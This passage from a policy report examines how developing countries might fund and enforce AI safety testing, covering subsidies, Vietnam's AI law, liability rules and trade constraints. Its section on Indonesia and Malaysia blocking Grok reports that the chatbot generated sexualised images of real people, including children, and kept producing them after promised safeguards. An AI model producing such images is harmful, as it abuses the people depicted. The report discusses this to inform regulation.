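The Affordable Medicines Facility for malaria tried subsidy on a much larger scale. From 2010, donors paid manufacturers most of the price of effective malaria medicines in eight pilots across seven African countries, including Uganda. Only medicines that met the Global Fund's quality rules qualified, and importers sold them through ordinary shops. An evaluation by Tougher and colleagues in The Lancet in 2012 found that the price in private shops fell by $1.28 to $4.82 per adult dose in six of the pilots. The share of outlets stocking the medicines rose by 26 to 52 percentage points in every pilot except those in Niger and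 Madagascar.

The evaluation compared each place before and after the subsidy scheme began, but did not compare them with similar countries outside the scheme, so other changes may have contributed to the results. The subsidy also reached many people who did not need it. A study cited by Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues found that only 38% of adults seeking malaria treatment at drug shops in Kenya had malaria. Each unnecessary course of treatment costs donors money and may leave the patient's real illness untreated.

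For AI, a donor could pay the difference in price between a cheap model and a safer one. At the prices given earlier, GPT-5.5 would cost the advice line about $4,000 a month more than Kimi, or 1.3 cents more per question. That is cheap if GPT-5.5 prevents even a few poisonings. Somebody would first have to test whether it is better than Kimi in Luganda, because otherwise the donor could be wasting the money.

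A tested public service could also push other AI services to improve, as the saleswomen did with the shops. But the shops improved because customers could tell the difference in quality, at least roughly. A farmer can check two weather forecasts against the next day's weather. He is much less likely to notice that one chatbot gives better advice about a slow-acting pesticide, so a subsidy can replace a ban more safely for weather forecasts than for pesticide advice.

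### Five possible payers

| Payer | What it gains | How it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The model's maker | One certificate for many markets | Leave out a small country or language |
| The deployer | Contracts that require a certificate | Close, or carry on without one |
| The user | Safer advice | Switch to a free, untested chatbot |
| The importing state | Fewer injuries and better public services | Spend the money on something else |
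| A donor or the exporting state | Projects that work, or a good name for its exporters | End the programme, or test only for its own concerns |

The model's maker knows the model best and can spread the cost most widely, so it should pay for tests of dangers that are the same everywhere, such as a model helping with cyberattacks. But it has little reason to pay for a test in Luganda if it earns almost nothing in Uganda.

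Deployers know what their service is for and can correct its instructions or filters, so they should pay part of the cost of testing it. The amount should depend on their size and the harm they could do. A bank with a million customers can afford a full assessment, while a five-person company with a crop advice line may be able to afford a short one.

Users are the worst group to charge for the test. They benefit from it, but the poorest, who have the fewest other places to get advice, will leave first. Because the test's cost is fixed, the price then rises for those who stay. If a $10,000 test adds $1 each for 10,000 users and half of them leave, the rest have to pay $2 each.

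The importing state can pay for work that every deployer would otherwise repeat. Suppose it costs $20,000 to write and check 1,000 medical questions in Swahili, and $3,340 for clinicians to mark one system's answers. Ten companies each doing both would spend a total of $233,400. If the health ministry paid for one shared set of questions, each company would pay only the $3,340 for marking, and the total, including the ministry's share, would be $53,400.

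Donors are most useful where a language has too few speakers to attract a company and the state is too poor to pay. But they can withdraw their funding, as recent cuts in health aid have shown, so a testing scheme should not depend on them for its running costs. An exporting state has another reason to contribute, because one dangerous product can damage the reputation of all its companies. India's refunds for factory upgrades protect foreign patients as well as Indian ones, although the government's main aim was to help its own manufacturers.

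Whoever pays, the company being tested should not choose the tester or the version tested. Under Bharat NCAP, the carmaker pays for the crash test, but officials pick the car. An AI regulator could similarly charge each deployer a fee, pay the testers itself and draw the test questions from its own set.

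## What can a developing country enforce against an AI supplier?

A developing country can enforce AI rules against hospitals, banks and software companies on its own territory, but it has much less power over a developer in California or Hangzhou. Its strongest measure against a foreign service is to block it. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026, and its owner changed the product within days, though richer countries were pressing for the same changes. Blocking doesn't stop local companies from running an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

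### Five levers, from weakest to strongest

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Staff it needs | How a supplier can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Companies willing to follow it | A few people to write it | Ignore it |
| Conditions in public purchasing | Bidders for government contracts | Purchasing officers and a tester | Sell only to private customers |
| Licences in health, finance and telecoms | Hospitals, banks and phone companies | Existing inspectors with some AI training | Offer the product straight to the public |
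| Liability of local deployers | Local organisations with money to pay | Judges and expert witnesses | Disclaim liability in the contract |
| Blocking | Hosted services | A few officials, plus the internet providers | Users connect through another country |

Guidance can be a weak tool, as India's experience in March 2024 shows. The government issued an advisory of doubtful legal force telling platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models. Start-ups and investors objected, and the government dropped the permission requirement two weeks after issuing it.

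A government can set conditions on the AI it buys without passing a new law. In June 2026 Vietnam's science ministry issued criteria for choosing, testing and deploying AI platforms for civil servants, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Chính thức có bộ tiêu chí đánh giá nền tảng AI* (2026). A supplier that wants this work has to accept the testing, but it could still sell the public a different product that has been checked less carefully.

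A government can also use licences to set rules for private buyers of AI. *Ứng dụng AI trong ngân hàng sẽ được phân theo 3 mức* (Dân trí, 2026) reports that Vietnam's central bank has proposed sorting banks' AI systems into three levels of risk. A bank will take such a rule seriously, even if its AI supplier objects, because it cannot operate without its licence. Telecoms licences could work similarly where phone companies distribute AI, as Jio did with Google's free subscriptions in India. The regulator could let a phone company bundle a chatbot only if the chatbot had passed a test in the languages of the company's customers. The rule would not cover people who open the same chatbot in a browser.

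### Who is the provider of an open-weight model?

A software company that downloads Alibaba's Qwen model brings nothing through customs, and Alibaba may never learn how the company uses it. If a regulator wants to hold somebody in the country responsible for the model, legislators have to specify who is responsible.

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. The official translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines the provider as whoever puts a system on the market or into use under its own name or brand, even if someone else built it. Anyone who fine-tunes a model counts as a developer. A company in Hanoi that fine-tuned Qwen on medical texts and sold it as its own assistant would therefore be both provider and developer, and a hospital using it would be the deployer.

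Alibaba, by contrast, would have few duties just for publishing the model. According to index.vn, the law's implementing decree requires providers to classify AI systems by risk, but covers a model only when it is part of a particular system. VIR's *Artificial intelligence training policy must be clear* adds that the law recognises training as a separate activity but does not regulate it in detail.

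The EU is more lenient towards companies that modify a general-purpose model. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, such a company normally takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost no small developer would reach that threshold, but one that sells a high-risk system still has duties for that system.

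Vietnam's approach gives inspectors a company they can visit, but that company may not understand the underlying model well. A company using Qwen, for example, cannot look up what Alibaba trained it on, and may not have the money to find a hidden fault. The definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-commercial use. A fraudster would be breaking other laws, but is very unlikely to register.

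### Who pays when the system does harm?

In Vietnam, if a high-risk AI system causes damage even though everyone ran it according to the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim. The deployer can then ask the provider or developer for reimbursement, subject to any agreement between them. The deployer is exempt only if the victim deliberately caused all the damage, or in cases such as a natural disaster or state of emergency.

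Suppose a high-risk system built on Qwen 3 injures a patient in a Hanoi hospital, causing 500 million dong (about $19,000) in damage. The patient can claim from the hospital, which is local and probably has some money, without having to sue a company in China. The hospital can try to recover the money from the local company that sold it the system. That company will struggle to recover it from Alibaba, because Qwen 3's licence disclaims liability as far as the law allows. If the local company is as small as JibuDocs in Nairobi, one such claim could use up most of its development budget.

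The hospital therefore has a good reason to ask for test results before it buys, or to insist that the seller carry insurance, which the law encourages. This pressure costs the regulator nothing, but it depends on patients discovering that AI contributed to their injury and on courts being able to decide whether it did. It also depends on the system being on the high-risk list, because the special rule covers only listed systems.

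### What Vietnam requires so far

That list took effect on 15 August 2026 and names 46 kinds of system, according to the law firm MoFo. Transport accounts for 31 of them, ethnicity and religion for seven, education for three, health and banking for two each, and litigation for one. Bad pesticide advice can kill, but the list has no category for farming, so a Vietnamese equivalent of Sunflower would probably not face the strictest duties.

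A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before use. An outside body must certify some kinds of system, and providers may assess the rest themselves. The provider must also manage risks, keep technical records and make sure a person can step in. It does not have to reveal source code or model parameters. After a serious incident, authorities can order a suspension, a recall or a new assessment.

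The implementing decree sets a deadline of 72 hours for reporting urgent incidents and five working days for other serious ones, with a further report due within 15 days, according to the law firm Tilleke's *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026).

Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If their system requires outside certification, they also need a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* records that the government dropped a separate proposal on local operations when it signed the decree in April 2026. Tilleke notes that the decree does not explain how the duty to have a representative applies to services supplied from abroad. A chatbot company with no office, staff or bank account in Vietnam could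 supply its service there without a representative at little risk.

The penalties are also uncertain. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026) describes a Vietnamese decree that caps fines in the digital technology industry at 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million for organisations. These fines apply from 22 December 2026, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026). It is unclear whether they cover breaches of the AI law, which repealed parts of the earlier digital technology law and left the government to set administrative penalties for such breaches.

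In Vietnam, a fine of 200 million dong is only about $7,600. The European Commission estimates that meeting the EU's requirements for one high-risk system and checking compliance costs at least €9,000. Compliance would probably cost less in Vietnam, where wages are lower, but a company could still find it cheaper to risk the fine. Suspension of the system is a more serious threat because it stops the company's income.

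Little enforcement is possible yet. Systems already in use before March 2026 have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance. The online portal through which providers must notify the ministry had not opened by early June 2026. The law promises small companies help with assessment costs, and free document templates and self-assessment tools, which should make it harder for them to argue that they cannot comply.

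### India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria

None of these four countries had a general AI law in force at the start of 2026, so their regulators relied mainly on laws about data, online content and consumer protection.

| | AI-specific rules in early 2026 | Maximum fine under data protection law | Action against a foreign technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Voluntary guidelines, plus rules on AI-generated content | 2.5 billion rupees, with most duties starting in 2027 | Ordered X to deal with Grok's sexualised images, 2026 |
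| Brazil | Bill passed by the Senate, awaiting the lower house | 2% of Brazilian turnover, up to 50 million reais | Stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' data, 2024 |
| Kenya | National strategy, no statute | 5 million shillings or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower | Court ordered Worldcoin to delete biometric data, 2025 |
| Nigeria | Bill before parliament | 10 million naira or 2% of revenue, whichever is higher | Fined Meta $220 million over WhatsApp, 2024 |

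Much of the difference between Kenya and Nigeria arises because Kenya caps fines at the lower of two figures and Nigeria at the higher. If a foreign company earned $100 million a year in each country, Kenya could fine it at most 5 million shillings, or about $39,000, even though 1% of its earnings there would be $1 million. Nigeria could fine it $2 million, which is 2% of its earnings there.

Nigeria's competition and consumer agency fined Meta $220 million after investigating how WhatsApp handled Nigerians' data. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, and the services stayed. An existing law with large penalties and an agency willing to enforce it may therefore achieve more than a new AI law with small penalties. But Meta had Nigerian advertising revenue to lose, unlike the developer of a free open-weight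 model.

Brazil's data protection authority also got results quickly. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or pay 50,000 reais a day. Meta suspended some AI features in Brazil, and about two months later the authority let it resume training under a plan to tell users more and make it easier for them to object. The daily fine was trivial for Meta, which was presumably more worried about a long dispute with the regulator in one of its largest markets.

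Brazil's AI bill would set duties graded by risk and fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. Nigeria's bill would allow fines of up to 2% of a company's revenue in Nigeria. India's government decided against a general AI law in November 2025, but in February 2026 it tightened its rules on online content. Platforms must now label AI-generated material and remove unlawful posts within three hours of an order. Those that don't comply can lose their legal protection against claims over what users post. India's rules deal with fake images much better than with private chatbot errors, such as telling a patient the wrong dose.

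### What happened when Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, developed by xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok produced such images on a large scale, including some of children, and posted them publicly. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January 2026, demanding effective safeguards. It considered the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users reporting images after publication.

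On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and summoned X's representatives, and Malaysia blocked it on 11 January. Both governments said they would keep it blocked until there were proper safeguards. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

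Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after X reported that it had added the safeguards. Indonesia lifted its block on 1 February, after X sent a letter listing the steps it had taken, and warned that it would restore the block if X broke its promises. The dispute lasted about a month, far less time than an ordinary lawsuit or drafting a law would take.

The blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia probably contributed to the change, but X was under other pressure too. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general opened one two days later, and India had already ordered X to act. X might have made the same change without the blocks. The safeguards were also incomplete. Fewer sexualised images were being posted publicly by the time Reuters reporters tested the Grok chatbot, but it still produced them in response to most of the reporters'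 requests, even when told that the people shown had not consented.

Malaysia and Indonesia could reopen access to Grok based on a letter from the company, but only testing could show whether its promise was true. A few officials could have done this by using ordinary accounts to request forbidden images. The abuse was also unusually easy to see. If Grok had been giving dangerous medical advice in Javanese, only the person who asked would have seen each bad answer, and the government might not have known there was anything to block.

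Blocking a service also takes it away from every user, including those who use it to study or work, though anyone with a virtual private network can get round the block. A government could misuse the power to block unsafe chatbots, for example by switching off one that criticises the president. Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months from June 2021 after the company deleted a post by its president, and a West African regional court later ruled the ban unlawful. A published test for blocking, a time limit and a right of appeal would make such abuse harder.

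Blocking a service can nevertheless force a company with no local office to comply. Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024 after the company closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. Within six weeks X had named one, paid its fines and obeyed the court's orders to suspend accounts. Vietnam may need to threaten a similar block if foreign AI providers ignore its rule on representatives.

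### Can a country that only deploys AI regulate it?

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance*, an essay the University of Oxford published in December 2024, that a developing country can enforce rules against an AI supplier. They distinguish developer states, mainly the United States and China, from deployer states, where companies adapt existing models. A deployer state can punish a local company without help from abroad. Building an application also costs far less than training a leading model, so they expect many small and medium-sized deployers rather than a few very large ones.

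In their view, a market like this makes enforcement easier. A company that obeys the rules wants the authorities to catch a rival that saves money by breaking them, so it may complain or sue. Deployers also want safer models from their suppliers and somebody to share liability with, so they could be allies of the regulator. A ministry that cannot match Google's salaries may still be able to hire people who understand how a local company has adapted a model.

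Much of this fits the Vietnamese law, but having many deployers also makes inspection harder. A country with one large AI company can send all its inspectors there, while a country with 500 small services has to find them first. Lawsuits between rivals need courts that can hear technical cases promptly. The argument also depends on a competitive market, and a small language may have only one service, with no competitor to report it.

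Chowdhury and Das warn about AI laws that governments cannot enforce. Such a law could also leave patients worse off than no law. A patient who knows that nobody checks medical chatbots may ask a nurse as well, but she may stop if the government announces a strict AI law, because she may reasonably think that somebody has checked the chatbot. Similarly, in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, the label, which a third of the bad systems received, was least useful where bad systems were most common.

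Under Vietnam's notification system, a provider declares its own risk level, and the portal automatically issues an identification code and an electronic confirmation. The register will be valuable, because the ministry needs to know which systems exist before it can inspect them. But a company could print the code on its website and let customers mistake it for a certificate. The ministry could prevent this by publishing next to each code whether anyone outside the company has tested the system, and when.

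AI laws could plausibly give people false confidence, though there is no good evidence yet on whether they do. This risk is another reason for a small regulator to start with a single sector, such as health.

*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) warns that licensing schemes and heavy reporting duties that suit the EU or China could stifle start-ups in Nairobi, slow the spread of useful tools and even threaten human rights. Rich countries worry mostly about misuse, whereas poorer ones also worry about missing the benefits. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues instead that safety helps new technology spread. It cites M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which people adopted widely because its backing and security reassured them.

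M-PESA is encouraging, but it is a single success, and people can check whether their money has arrived more easily than they can check a diagnosis. LaForge objects mainly to copying foreign rules, and Wiaterek and colleagues also want rules that suit local conditions, so the two positions are closer than they look.

Hacker and colleagues accept that a deployer state's local rules cannot remove every risk in a general model and that only a few governments can enforce their laws abroad. They suggest that deployer states form coalitions in the bodies that write international standards, where each national member usually has one vote. The EU's AI Act gives such standards legal weight by presuming that a company that meets the recognised ones also meets the matching parts of the Act. But a small country would need to send people who can follow the technical work for its vote to have much influence.

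### Trade rules and the fear of retaliation

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict minimum safety standards less than ministers sometimes fear. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets a country set safety requirements for goods, including X-ray machines with built-in AI, if it treats imports no worse than local products and restricts trade no more than necessary. The country must normally base its requirements on international standards where suitable ones exist, and must let other members comment on drafts that depart from those standards and could significantly affect trade.

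Under Article 12 of the agreement, other members should not expect developing countries to adopt international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs, and the committee that oversees the agreement can grant these countries temporary exceptions. Members must also advise them on request about setting up bodies to test products. These provisions help a country that wants a simpler test, but they rarely oblige anyone to pay for a laboratory.

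A hosted chatbot is a service, and a separate WTO agreement covers services. A government's freedom to restrict services under that agreement depends largely on which markets it promised to open. Even in those markets, it can defend a restriction that is necessary to protect health or public morals. A safety test that applied equally to ChatGPT and a local competitor would be easier to defend than a ban on foreign chatbots.

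Winning a WTO case does not guarantee a small country anything. Antigua and Barbuda successfully challenged American restrictions on online gambling in 2005. The United States did not change its law to comply, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which was too little to put much pressure on the United States. The WTO's appeal body has no judges and has not worked since December 2019, so a losing government can now stall a case by appealing.

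Retaliation outside the WTO is the more immediate danger. When President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods in July 2025, his main reason was the prosecution of Brazil's former president, but he also cited Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. Those orders alone might not have provoked the tariff. Still, a minister in a smaller country could easily conclude that fining an American AI company might cost exporters far more than the fine raised.

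Recent trade agreements with the United States directly limit some of the rules that developing countries can set. Under a framework announced in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to accept cars built to American safety standards, as well as American approvals of medicines and medical devices. Malaysia promised in October 2025 not to tax American companies' digital services. Indonesia signed its full agreement on 19 February 2026. The next day, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the American tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling weakened the tariff threat that had produced these deals, but it did not by itself cancel the promises, and the United States can still impose tariffs under other laws. A regulator should check whether the relevant promise has been ratified and is in force before giving up a safety rule.

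Under its promise on medicines, Indonesia would rely on the FDA's assessment of each product. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks some of them later, so Indonesia would be accepting cars without an outside certificate. A similar promise about AI could be worse if it required a country to accept an American company's own English-language tests for a service in Javanese.

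### Testing capacity or only principles?

Regional bodies could give small countries more bargaining power, because a company that might ignore Uganda would find it harder to ignore all of East Africa. So far, these bodies have mostly produced principles: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024, and the African Union adopted a continental strategy the same year. Neither body can approve a product or fine a company. East Africa's joint medicine reviews are a better model, because they give each government a report it can act on.

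China is offering technology along with principles. CKGSB Knowledge's *China’s AI push to the Global South* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community at the September 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, to cooperate on models, applications and technical training. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) describes several initiatives, including China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

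Technical training from China could build testing capacity if it taught officials to find faults in models as well as use them. But China would also be supplying many of the models those officials inspect. The same concern applies to American help, since CAISI's parent agency describes its international work as a way to promote American interests. A regulator could reduce the risk by taking training from both countries and running the same tests on Qwen and ChatGPT.

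Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact is only a set of aims for now, but the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks could help poorer countries most, if someone pays for them and shares the results. India, Brazil and Indonesia will take part as G20 members, but Kenya and Nigeria will have to rely on the African Union's seat, and Vietnam has no seat of its own.

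Nuclear power offers a precedent for combining rules with practical help. Wiaterek and colleagues say the International Atomic Energy Agency includes safety standards in its wider programmes to build a country's skills and infrastructure. They contrast this with the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated. LaForge suggests a partnership that would pool AI resources, much as Gavi, an international alliance, buys vaccines for poorer countries.

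A pooled buyer could give a large AI developer a reason to want to pass a test in a small language, which none of the current proposals promises to do. Suppose ten health ministries each plan to spend $300,000 a year on an AI medical assistant. Each is a minor customer alone, but together they could offer a contract worth $3 million a year, spend 5% of it ($150,000) on testing by local clinicians, and refuse any supplier that failed.
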